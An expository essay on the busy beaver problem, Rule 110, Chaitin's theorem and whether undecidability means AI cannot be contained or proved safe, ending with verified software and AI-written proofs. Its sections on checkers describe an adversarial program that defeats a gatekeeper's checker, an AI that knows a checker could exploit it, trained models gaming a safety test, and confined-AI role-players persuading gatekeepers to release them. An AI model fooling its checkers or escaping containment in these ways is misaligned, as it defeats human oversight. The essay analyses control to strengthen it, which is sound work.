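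If odd and even were coin flips, we could calculate the chance P(*n*) that the counter ever falls to −1 from *n*. The next flip takes it to *n* + 2 or *n* − 1 with equal probability, so P(*n*) = ½P(*n* + 2) + ½P(*n* − 1). The solution is P(*n*) = *r*ⁿ⁺¹, where *r* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With the counter above 2³⁷, the chance is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

Hardly anyone doubts that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody has proved it. The calculation assumes random coin flips, whereas the starting value of 8 determines every later value. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100 per cent chance of halting to a machine that provably never halts. For another six-state machine, the informal estimate is unhelpful because it gives about a 3 in 5 chance of running forever and a 2 in 5 chance of halting.

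The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. It holds that repeatedly applying this rule to any positive whole number always leads to 1. Brubaker corrects the popular claim that Antihydra encodes the conjecture. As far as anyone knows, solving one problem would not settle the other, although the same techniques might help with both.

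Some questions about Antihydra are easy. Its counter is already above 2³⁷ and falls by at most 1 in each round, so it can't reach −1, the value at which Antihydra halts, within the next 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) rounds. Whether Antihydra ever halts is an open question, and it is hard because it covers all future rounds.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

There may be an undiscovered proof of whether Antihydra halts. For some slightly longer machines, no such proof exists in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms of mathematics. One of these machines goes through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but that cannot be proved in ZF. The proof would also show that ZF is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

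Since 2016 people have competed to build such a machine with as few states as possible. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records, from 7,910 states in May 2016 to 432 in August 2025. Four more records followed in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov set the latest, 215 states, on 21 October. The table of a 215-state machine fits into about 525 bytes, shorter than many emails.

The smallest number of states at which ZF fails to determine the busy beaver value is thus at most 215. It is at least 6, because the five-state proof uses only techniques that ZF allows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once conjectured that it is no more than 20. After the six-state record of 2025, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (Aaronson, 2025) whether he should lower that figure to 7, 8 or 9.

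This limit applies to ZF, not to knowledge in general. Someone who believes that ZF is consistent already has a reason to believe that the machine never halts, and adding the consistency of ZF as an axiom makes the proof immediate. But the stronger axioms would still not settle whether some other machines halt. So no fixed set of axioms is enough to settle the question for every program, even if we only consider programs that start on a blank tape. However, the 215-state machine was built specifically to search for a contradiction in ZF, so its existence doesn't show how often useful programs raise such questions.

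### Rule 110

An even shorter rule, the cellular automaton Rule 110, can carry out any computation. At each step, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless it and both its neighbours are black. In every other case it becomes white.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can compute anything a Turing machine can, given a suitable starting row. In his construction, patterns travel along the row and carry out the steps of a computation by changing one another when they collide. Because Rule 110 is universal, no procedure can answer every question about what eventually happens from an arbitrary starting row. The rule fits in one byte, but the starting row has to contain the program, which can be any length, so the size of the rule alone understates the size of the system.

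Stephen Wolfram, who popularised the study of such automata, concluded more broadly that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. He calls this the principle of computational equivalence. If he is right, a person or computer trying to predict such a process has no advantage over it, and can find out what it does only by running it or doing equivalent work. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and he has suggested that it explains why complex systems in nature are so hard to model. The principle is a hypothesis, not a theorem, and the universality of Rule 110 is one example that supports it.

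Irreducibility is hard to establish even for a single process, because one that seems to need step-by-step simulation may have an unnoticed shortcut. Antihydra's sequence has a partial shortcut. To advance *x* by *t* rounds, we can split it into a high part and its last *t* binary digits. Each round multiplies the high part by 3 (once we allow for the halving), so a single multiplication by 3ᵗ advances it through all *t* rounds, and only the last *t* digits remain to be processed. Greg Kuperberg wrote a program that applies this trick repeatedly. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the time for direct simulation grows with the square of that number.

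A universal system can also have properties that hold for every starting row. Rule 110 is universal, but the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears in it after the first row. Five neighbouring cells depend only on the seven cells around them in the previous row, so there are 2⁷ = 128 cases to check, and none produces the pattern. If this pattern were the forbidden command, Rule 110 would be provably safe after its first row, whatever program it ran.

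### Predicting at a coarser scale

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied another way around irreducibility, which is to predict a system in less detail. They grouped an automaton's cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single larger cell, and looked for a new rule that the larger cells would follow.

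*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes a consistency test that the new rule must pass. Blurring the starting row and then applying the new rule must produce the same picture as running the original automaton and then blurring the result. If it does, someone who wants only the blurred picture can leave out the small-scale details from the start.

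Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, from the most orderly to the most complex, including one automaton that was universal. Rule 110, the standard example of irreducibility, became much simpler and predictable in its blurred form. Physics relies on similar simplifications. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions even though people can still predict the room's temperature.

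A blurred picture can pass the consistency test and still be useless. If we turn every block white, both routes lead to an all-white row, and we learn nothing. Blurring also does not always make a system predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that their method can produce a smaller automaton that is itself irreducible. Whether blurring helps depends on which details we need. We can learn the temperature of a room from a blurred description, but not whether one particular molecule will hit a detector. If a program controls machinery, blurring may erase a single forbidden command.

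### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

Landry has a different argument for unpredictability, based on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on the shortest possible programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A string that records a million coin flips usually has high complexity, because no program can print it that is much shorter than one containing the whole string. Changing the language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

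A simple count shows that most strings are close to incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. To shorten one by more than 20 bits, we need a program of at most *n* − 21 bits. The number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²¹ = 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ − 1.

Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 2²⁰ of the strings, or about one in a million, can be shortened by that much.

Although nearly all long strings have high complexity, we can rarely prove that a particular one does. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem is that, for any consistent set of axioms able to express basic facts about programs, there is a limit L such that the axioms never prove of any specific string that its complexity exceeds L. The proof works like this:

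1. Write a program that goes through all proofs from the axioms until it finds one showing that some specific string has complexity greater than L. The program then prints that string and stops.
2. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus the bits needed to write down the number L. If L is 20,000, that number takes 15 bits, so the whole program has 10,015 bits.
3. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would have printed a string that, according to the axioms, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print.
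4. The axioms can also verify that the shorter program prints the string, so they would contradict themselves. If they are consistent, the search never succeeds.

The theorem limits proofs that a string has no short program. Once we have found a short program for a string, we can easily show that the string has one by running the program and looking at the output.

### Are most programs already in their simplest form?

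In an online discussion of whether AI can be aligned, Landry cites Chaitin for two claims. The first is that no general procedure can determine whether a given algorithm could be simplified, which is correct if "simplified" means "replaced with a shorter program that does the same thing". The second is that most algorithms, including nearly all the interesting ones in everyday use, are already in their simplest form. He infers from this that nobody can predict the eventual outcomes of most algorithms with less computation than running them takes.

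A commenter on the forum objected that one can add a line such as `foobar1234 = 123` to any program without changing what it does, and the resulting program is not in its simplest form. Since one can add any number of these lines, every program has infinitely many longer equivalents. The commenter also thought that most Python programs on the code-sharing site GitHub could be shortened, and asked Landry for a theorem with a clear definition of "most".

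The counting argument does not prove that theorem. It concerns strings chosen at random, with equal probability, from all those of a given length, and people do not write software that way. Ordinary source code constantly repeats the same names and phrases, which is why file-compression tools can shrink it. Padding shows that Landry's claim has no definite meaning until he chooses a way of counting programs, though it doesn't prove that most programs are compressible under every way of counting.

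Even if he is right about "most", his conclusion does not follow, because the length of the shortest equivalent program does not measure the work needed to predict the outcome. For example, a program could consist of the instruction "print" followed by a string of a million coin flips. The counting bound makes it almost certain that no equivalent program is more than a few dozen bits shorter. Yet the program is about as predictable as a program can be, since its output is written in its code. If the specification forbids a certain word in the output, a search function can check for it.

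Compressible programs can be hard to predict, too. If we add a thousand useless lines to Antihydra, the result is easy to shorten, but determining whether it ever halts is just as hard as before. Shortening a program doesn't generally make it faster either, because the shortest version may run much more slowly than a longer one that stores tables of results.

A result about time would suit Landry's purpose better than one about length. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, shows that some problems that can be solved within a given time limit cannot be solved by any program in substantially less time. But the theorem does not imply that most programs lack a large shortcut, and it concerns complete answers on all inputs. Someone can tell whether the clipped program's output is between 0 and 10 without doing the hashing or finding a faster way to do it.

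Landry also applies his claim to the world as a whole. He argues that a predictor inside the world has no computational advantage over it, so the predictor cannot foresee the outcomes that matter. His argument is a good reason to think that no computer could forecast every detail of its surroundings. But astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without tracking the molecules in the Moon, because its large-scale motion hardly depends on them. For a world with an advanced AI, we would need to know whether we could use a similarly coarse description to predict whether humans survive. Landry may be right that we could not, but Chaitin's theorem gives no reason to think so.

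## Does the undecidability of program behaviour mean that no AI can be proved safe?

Landry's argument from Chaitin's theorem relies on an unproved claim about most programs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion more directly. It uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, even in principle. "Superintelligence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that outdoes the best human minds in practically every field. The paper attracted a lot of press coverage, and CSER complained that many popular summaries treated it as refuting the whole idea of designing complex AI without unintended consequences.

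### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to the output. R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program it receives as data. Such a superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

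Alfonseca and colleagues split the task in two. A function Harm(R, D) would determine whether running R on D harms people. A function Control(R, D) would call Harm, then block the run if the answer is yes and allow it otherwise. They assume that "harm" has a precise definition, so the word's vagueness doesn't affect the argument. The proof reuses the forbidden-command construction, with harm as the forbidden command. A program HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a Harm function that was always right would solve the halting problem. The proof is valid. Alfonseca and colleagues accurately write that no single algorithm can solve an arbitrary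 instance of the containment problem, but the title of their paper claims much more.

Their definition of containment is also demanding, because Control must let every harmless program run. A controller that blocked everything, or ran only programs that had been proved harmless, would keep people safe but fail the definition. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would mean giving up the benefits of a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to block everything, but a controller can be useful without being right about every program.

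To apply the result about programs in general to a superintelligence, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" assumes that the superintelligence's program, R, can simulate any Turing machine, that its input, D, can contain any input for one, and that the language of R includes the instruction HarmHumans(). This assumption is not enough to make the superintelligence's safety undecidable, because a program can simulate every Turing machine, in a language with a harmful instruction, and never execute that instruction. For example, there is no general way to tell whether the programs people type into a programmable calculator with unlimited memory will finish, but whatever they type, the calculator only sends the result to its display.

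The reduction works for an AI if, for any program T and input I, some input to the AI would make it run T on I and then cause harm. But we already know that such an AI is unsafe, because we could give it a T that halts immediately. Nobody can tell in general which other inputs would also lead to harm, which matters to a controller deciding whether to run the AI on a particular input. The reduction does not provide an example of an AI that is safe on every input but that nobody can prove safe.

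### Arbitrary and particular programs

CSER replied in February 2021 that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

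An argument that no AI can be proved safe must show that, for each AI anyone might build, no method can prove it safe. It is not enough that no single method works for every program.

The distinction is a little less clear than CSER suggests, because HaltHarm is one particular program and the proof varies only its input. So a question about a particular program can be undecidable if it needs a separate answer for each of infinitely many inputs. But a proof of safety makes a single claim about all the inputs. For example, the bound on the clipped program with an interpreter inside is provable, even though whether that program halts is undecidable.

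CSER also answers the assumption about universality by suggesting that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems that people want solved are not arbitrary, so an AI would mostly run routines that are likely to finish and be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people are still not unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to compute for reasons.

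This suggestion is harder to follow now that AI assistants routinely write and run programs. It isn't essential, though, because a developer can let an AI run anything and prove a limit on the effects, as with the calculator. CSER also goes too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult, yet nobody has proved what it will do, though a proof may exist. CSER does acknowledge that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

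### The "proves too much" test

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* is a forum post about whether one AI could learn another's properties from its source code. In the discussion below it, a co-author of CSER's reply objects that the argument proves too much, because if it were sound, nobody could show that any program has any property, which we know is false.

Take a program that adds two whole numbers, neither of them negative:

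```
add(x, y):
    while y > 0:
        x = x + 1
        y = y - 1
    return x
```

The argument would go like this. `add` is a program. "Outputs the sum of its two inputs" is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, this property is undecidable. Therefore, nobody can prove that `add` outputs the sum of its inputs.

The argument's premises are true, but its conclusion is false. Each round of the loop adds 1 to *x* and subtracts 1 from *y*, so *x* + *y* never changes. Since *y* falls by 1 each time, it eventually reaches 0 and the loop ends. At that point *x* equals the original total. This proves the program correct for infinitely many pairs of numbers, even though no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it adds.

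The test shows only that "an AI is a program" is not enough to conclude "nobody can prove it safe". It does not rule out arguments that add a premise true of advanced AI and false of `add`, such as Landry and Ellen's premises about learning and contact with the world. Those premises may be good reasons to doubt that anyone will prove an AI safe, but they must justify that doubt without Rice's theorem, because the theorem applies to `add` just as much as to an AI.

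People still argue that undecidability alone rules out complete guarantees of AI safety. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching ethics alongside computability, applies Rice's theorem to content moderation, code review and the verification of "aligned" AI, and concludes that guarantees in these areas can never be total. That conclusion holds for a service that promises a verdict on any program its customers upload, but not for a guarantee about one system. The proposal's classroom exercise would show students this difference, because it asks them which current products make claims that would require deciding a semantic property of arbitrary programs.

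### Do developers receive arbitrary code?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts CSER's distinction in theory but thinks it won't help in practice. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that our task is fortunately not to control a machine that might as well have arrived from outer space, but Yampolskiy thinks that probably will be our task.

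He bases this on a count of researchers. A leading machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS attracts more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there attracts perhaps 100. He infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1 per cent chance of building an early AGI. If they were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would count as 1,000 people against 9,900, and their chance would rise to about 9 per cent. In the remaining 91 per cent of cases, he says, we would have to deal with an arbitrary AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he guesses that 10 in 100 AGI projects employ a safety team.

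Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first AGI, since some researchers are more likely to build it than others. Even if the percentages were right, they would not support Yampolskiy's argument, because he uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. In the theorem, it means that a checker has to be right about every program, including one built from the checker's own code to defeat it. Yampolskiy means a program whose makers did not have safety in mind. Such a program is still a particular program, and someone else may be able to prove things about it.

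The way people produce modern AI supports a better argument, although Yampolskiy does not rely on it. Developers use an automatic procedure to adjust a neural network's billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing the network line by line. They may have little idea why the final numbers work. Russell extended his warning to methods that guarantee we won't understand the result, and gave simulated evolution as an example.

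Even so, a trained network is a particular program. When training stops, the developers have its complete text, which is some code and a long list of numbers. Even Landry's message from space would be a particular program once it arrived, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about it.

We lack a reason to expect that the network meets a specification. Whoever wrote `add` knew that the total stays constant, and the proof only had to spell this out. Training leaves no such explanation, so an analyst has to find one, and there may be none because the network may not meet the specification. I think this is the real point of the "arbitrary code" reply, and it is a serious problem. Better tools or a different way of training might reduce it, though no tool can make an undecidable question decidable.

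Developers come closer to the situation the theorem describes if they want one automatic test for every model they will ever train, especially if training rewards models for passing it. Some models might then exploit the test's blind spots. But even these models would be a restricted class of programs, with a shared design and limited size, so theorems about all programs would not settle what a test could achieve.

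Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that AI must be at least as hard to analyse as the worst small programs. When they wrote, the five-state busy beaver problem was unsolved, and about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever without anyone having proved it. An AI has vastly more states, so they thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting it would be harder. Mathematicians have since solved the five-state problem, so the example no longer holds. The comparison was weak anyway, because the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Adding a million useless instructions to `add` makes it no harder to prove correct, as long as the proof can show that they change nothing.

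### What a time limit buys

Rice's theorem concerns what a program does if it can run forever, but people mostly want to know what an AI will do today or in the next ten years. Running a closed program on a given input for N steps shows whether it sends a forbidden command within those steps.

In his interview, Yampolskiy objects that someone who watches a program for ten minutes and approves it may be killed by it in the eleventh. This shows that N has to cover the whole period of use, not that the method fails. If the owner can reliably shut the program down after ten minutes, what it would have done in the eleventh doesn't matter, unless it has already started something that continues after the shutdown.

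Running the program can also take many steps, and reading its code is not always faster. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves this for a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs that an AI assistant submits. Suppose the gatekeeper has a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will send a forbidden command within its first N steps. An adversary can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, sends the command if the checker outputs "permitted", and otherwise does nothing. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to send the command within N steps, its verdict is wrong. So a checker that is always right must take about N steps on this program, up to a constant factor, which is roughly as many as running the program in isolation.

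The adversary's program is short. Its length grows by about one bit each time N doubles, so an N of 10¹⁵ adds only about 50 bits. Pérez-Acle derives a similar limit for memory: a checker that is always right about every program with *m* bits of memory must use more than *m* bits minus an amount that depends on the checker's length. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's idea that a controller must match the complexity of what it controls is therefore nearly right for a checker that must judge every program of a given size, but it doesn't follow for a controller built for one system.

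These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", since a short test usually gave the right answer. That is reassuring if nobody is trying to defeat the checker, but an AI that knew how the checker worked could write an adversarial program on purpose.

Unknown inputs add to the computation needed. If a program accepts messages of 100 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, which is too many to test for even one step each. A proof like the one for `add` avoids both problems, because it covers every input without running the program.

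Showing that an AI is safe requires a model of the world, whether we test the program or prove something about its code. A program might order chemicals in a thousandth of a second and then stop, with the harm coming months later. If the program keeps running, its later inputs depend on how people respond to its earlier outputs, so we would have to simulate those people too to find out what it would do in ten years of use. The finite-time reply fully answers the claim that undecidability prevents us from knowing what an isolated program will do by a given time. For an AI that acts in the world, the computation we need is finite rather than impossible, but nobody knows how to set it up.

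### Fox's objection to the use of Rice's theorem

Fox (2024) makes a more technical criticism of Alfonseca and colleagues that also involves time limits. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, he argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, and Fox calls all other traits syntactic.

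A trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, since a slow machine can compute the same function as a fast one. Fox conjectures that intelligence includes such a limit, because a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent, however good its answers were. He thinks morality does too. If a self-driving bus full of schoolchildren has one second to avoid going over a cliff, deliberating for longer amounts to choosing to go over it.

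His argument about containment is different. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then continue exactly like a machine that had never written it. The two machines' outputs would be identical, but anyone watching the first machine's tape could learn the secret. If containment means that no secret leaks by any route, it depends on how a machine computes as well as what it outputs.

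Fox concludes that whether these traits are decidable is an open question. He proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable, and he suspects that containment may be one of them, partly because people playing a confined AI have talked their human gatekeepers into releasing them.

He is right about Rice's theorem, but his result offers less hope than it might seem to. The main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues reduces the halting problem directly to the problem of detecting harm, without using Rice's theorem, and similar reductions work for many syntactic traits. One is "always finishes within a time limit and never sends the forbidden command". The program described earlier runs *p* for *n* steps, where *n* is its input, and sends the command if *p* has halted by then. If the limit allows enough time for each *n*, this program has the trait exactly when *p* never halts, so deciding the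 trait would solve the halting problem.

Fox's time limits can grow with the length of the input, so they allow this construction. A time limit makes the question decidable only if it also leaves a finite number of cases to check. A fixed limit of N steps does this, because a program can read at most N symbols of its input in that time.

### Checkers that can answer "don't know"

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, notes that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish, all three at once, when checking a property such as "this agent stays within its refund limit". A sound analysis never approves a program that lacks the property, and a complete one approves every program that has it.

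Unlimited time does not solve this when a rule forbids something, because waiting can reveal violations but can never confirm that some safe programs have none. A checker that never approves an unsafe program must therefore fail to approve some safe ones.

Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that a sound checker can't approve. The program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and sends the forbidden command if it finds any. A sound checker can't accept such evidence, because the program would then break the rule. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe because it never sends the command. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can see that the program is safe and add it to the approved list, but the same method then produces another safe program that the extended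 checker can't approve.

Undecidability doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. There may be such a proof, or there may be an input on which the program causes harm, or its safety may depend on a question that nobody can answer yet. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A gatekeeper who doesn't need this program can refuse to run it.

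A checker that can answer "don't know" need never be wrong. Its owner can refuse to run any program that gets that answer, although this will block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues overlook this option when they say that, in the best case, we must accept a small but positive rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Their claim applies to a checker that has to answer yes or no every time.

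How many useful programs the checker refuses depends on who writes them. It may refuse most of them if they come from strangers who make no effort to write programs it can check. Programmers who know what the checker accepts can write for it. Coq accepts only programs that it can verify will halt, and people still write useful programs in it. The refund limit is even easier to satisfy. A developer can send every refund through a short routine that keeps a running total and rejects any payment that would exceed the limit. The checker then needs to verify only that the routine works and that the agent has no other way to pay, without analysing how the agent decides.

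Pérez-Acle therefore suggests that a gatekeeper should aim for a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other safe programs can be left off the list. Little is lost even by excluding the safe program that a sound checker fails to approve, because that program never does anything visible, and anyone who wants the same result can submit a program that stops immediately.

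## Can a large program be proved safe if it is built for the proof?

A routine that enforces a refund limit is easy to verify because it is only a few lines long. Operating systems and compilers have thousands of lines, but engineers have verified some of them too, mostly by planning the program and the proof together.

### From five lines to thousands

A loop can repeat any number of times, so nobody can prove it correct by following every repetition. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that each repetition keeps true. The following program divides a whole number *a* by a whole number *b*, using only addition and subtraction:

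```
q = 0;  r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
return q, r
```

The specification is that if *a* is not negative and *b* is at least 1, the program stops and returns a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* such that *a* = *q* × *b* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*. A suitable invariant is "*a* = *q* × *b* + *r*, and *r* is not negative".

1. At the start, *q* is 0 and *r* is *a*, so the invariant is true.
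2. Each repetition takes *b* away from *r* and adds 1 to *q*, which leaves *q* × *b* + *r* unchanged. The loop repeats only while *r* is at least *b*, so *r* never becomes negative.
3. Since *b* is at least 1, *r* falls every time, and the loop must end.
4. When it ends, *r* is less than *b*. Together with the invariant, this is the specification.

If *b* is 0, the loop never ends and the proof does not apply, so whoever uses the program has to rule that case out.

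Finding the right invariant is the part that takes insight. "*r* is never more than *a*" is also true throughout, but it is too weak to prove anything about *q*. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier does part of the proof automatically. In complicated cases, programmers still have to supply invariants and other hints.

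In a large program, what people want and what the code does are usually too far apart to connect with a single proof, so refinement divides the proof into stages. Suppose a specification describes a guest list as a mathematical set of names, with one operation that adds a name and another that looks one up. A programmer might store the names in a sorted array to make lookups fast. To show that the array refines the set, the programmer defines which set each array represents and proves that every operation on the array gives the same answer as the matching operation on the set. Anyone who wants to know what a lookup returns can then reason about the set and ignore the array.

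The code can also be more definite than the specification. A specification might allow an operating system to run any waiting program next, while the code always picks the one that has waited longest. If every choice the specification permits is safe, the code's choice is safe too. But refinement carries over to the code only those properties that the specification describes. If the specification leaves out time, the proof gives no assurance about how long a lookup takes.

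Engineers also divide the proof into parts. Each part of the program has a contract, which states what the code that calls it must guarantee and what it guarantees in return. If a program calls the division routine a thousand times, the proof can use the contract each time, and nobody has to look at the loop again. Tegmark and Omohundro give an idealised estimate of how much this shortens the search for a proof. If finding a proof of *n* symbols means searching through 2ⁿ strings, two proofs of that length take 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ attempts, and one proof of twice the length takes 2²ⁿ. For *n* = 50, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ attempts instead of 10³⁰. Nobody searches this blindly, and the reduction depends on the program having parts with simple contracts. Someone has to design it that way, which is one reason verifying a finished program is so much harder.

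### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and the team that built it reported a machine-checked proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over 2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 11 of those 20 went into the proof of seL4 itself, and the rest went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

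The team wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. They made a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about than C, and avoided features of C that complicate proofs. They also kept interruptions out of most of the kernel, so they rarely had to consider two things happening at once. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the work on the proof found another 144.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and some assembly-language routines were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, which made the assumption about the compiler unnecessary.

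Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a compiler that translates C into assembly language, and a proof in Coq shows that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Leroy reported in 2009 that the work took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years.

Compilers offer a rare chance to compare verified software with ordinary software that does the same job. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, of the University of Utah, published the results of three years of testing. Their program, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in how the compiled programs behaved. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code from a valid program. In CompCert, the verified compiler, they found wrong-code bugs only in parts that the proof did not cover. After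 its developers fixed these, the researchers found no more in about six years of processor time.

The comparison is good evidence because random testing doesn't rely on the proof. If Leroy had proved the wrong theorem, the tests would probably have exposed it.

### Where verified systems still fail

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked more systematically for bugs in verified software. They examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers exchange messages to provide one service, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

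So the proofs seem to have eliminated the errors they were meant to eliminate. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the programs interacted with the outside world, because the developers had made false assumptions about it.

Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the rowhammer attack. Suppose someone proves from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change memory cell 2. If the program rapidly changes cells 1 and 3, on either side, the electrical disturbance can alter cell 2 even though the program never writes to it. The proof is logically valid but assumes ideal transistors rather than the real ones in the computer.

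The proof about the clipped program has the same weakness because it assumes the machine executes the code as written. An attacker who could flip the right bit might replace the 10 in the last line with a much larger number.

### A small checker for a large prover

If verifying 8,700 lines takes 20 person-years, people could never verify software as fast as they and their AI systems now write it. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will write the proofs as well. People would then be unable to follow the proofs and would have no reason to trust the systems that wrote them.

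They can still find out whether such a proof is valid, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding a number that divides 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm the answer "83 × 97" with one multiplication. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker compares each line with the rules, without needing to understand why the proof works or how anyone found it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a language for formal proofs. It can check any proof in standard set theory in time proportional to the proof's length.

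The theorems of Turing and Rice do not rule out this approach, because the checker only has to decide whether a given text proves a program safe, not whether the program is safe. The text is finite, so the checker always reaches an answer. The drawback, as with a checker that can return "don't know", is that some safe programs will come without a valid proof.

This also explains how a checker can be far simpler than the system it controls. A checker that must judge every program unaided may need about as much computation as the programs themselves, but if each program must come with a proof, whoever submits the program does that work. George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, software that includes a proof of its own compliance for the receiving computer to check. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

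However, the checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the one people wanted. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. No human programmer would submit that, but an automatic search for the shortest provable program would find it almost immediately. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Omissions like this matter more as AI gets better at finding programs that meet a specification.

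### Which programs has AI verified?

In 2023 the evidence that AI could write such proofs came mainly from mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro report that a system from OpenAI proved 56.5 per cent of a set of MetaMath theorems in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example with a program. An automated tool analysed a neural network that had learned to add, and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm correctly adds any numbers, including those outside the training set.

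DafnyBench, a larger test from 2024, takes about 780 verified Dafny programs and removes the invariants and other hints. A language model must supply enough of them for the verifier to accept each program again. The best model in 2024 succeeded on 68 per cent of the programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported that the best success rate had risen to 96 per cent in about a year. They also set a harder task, in which the model must write both the program and the proof from a formal specification. The success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq.

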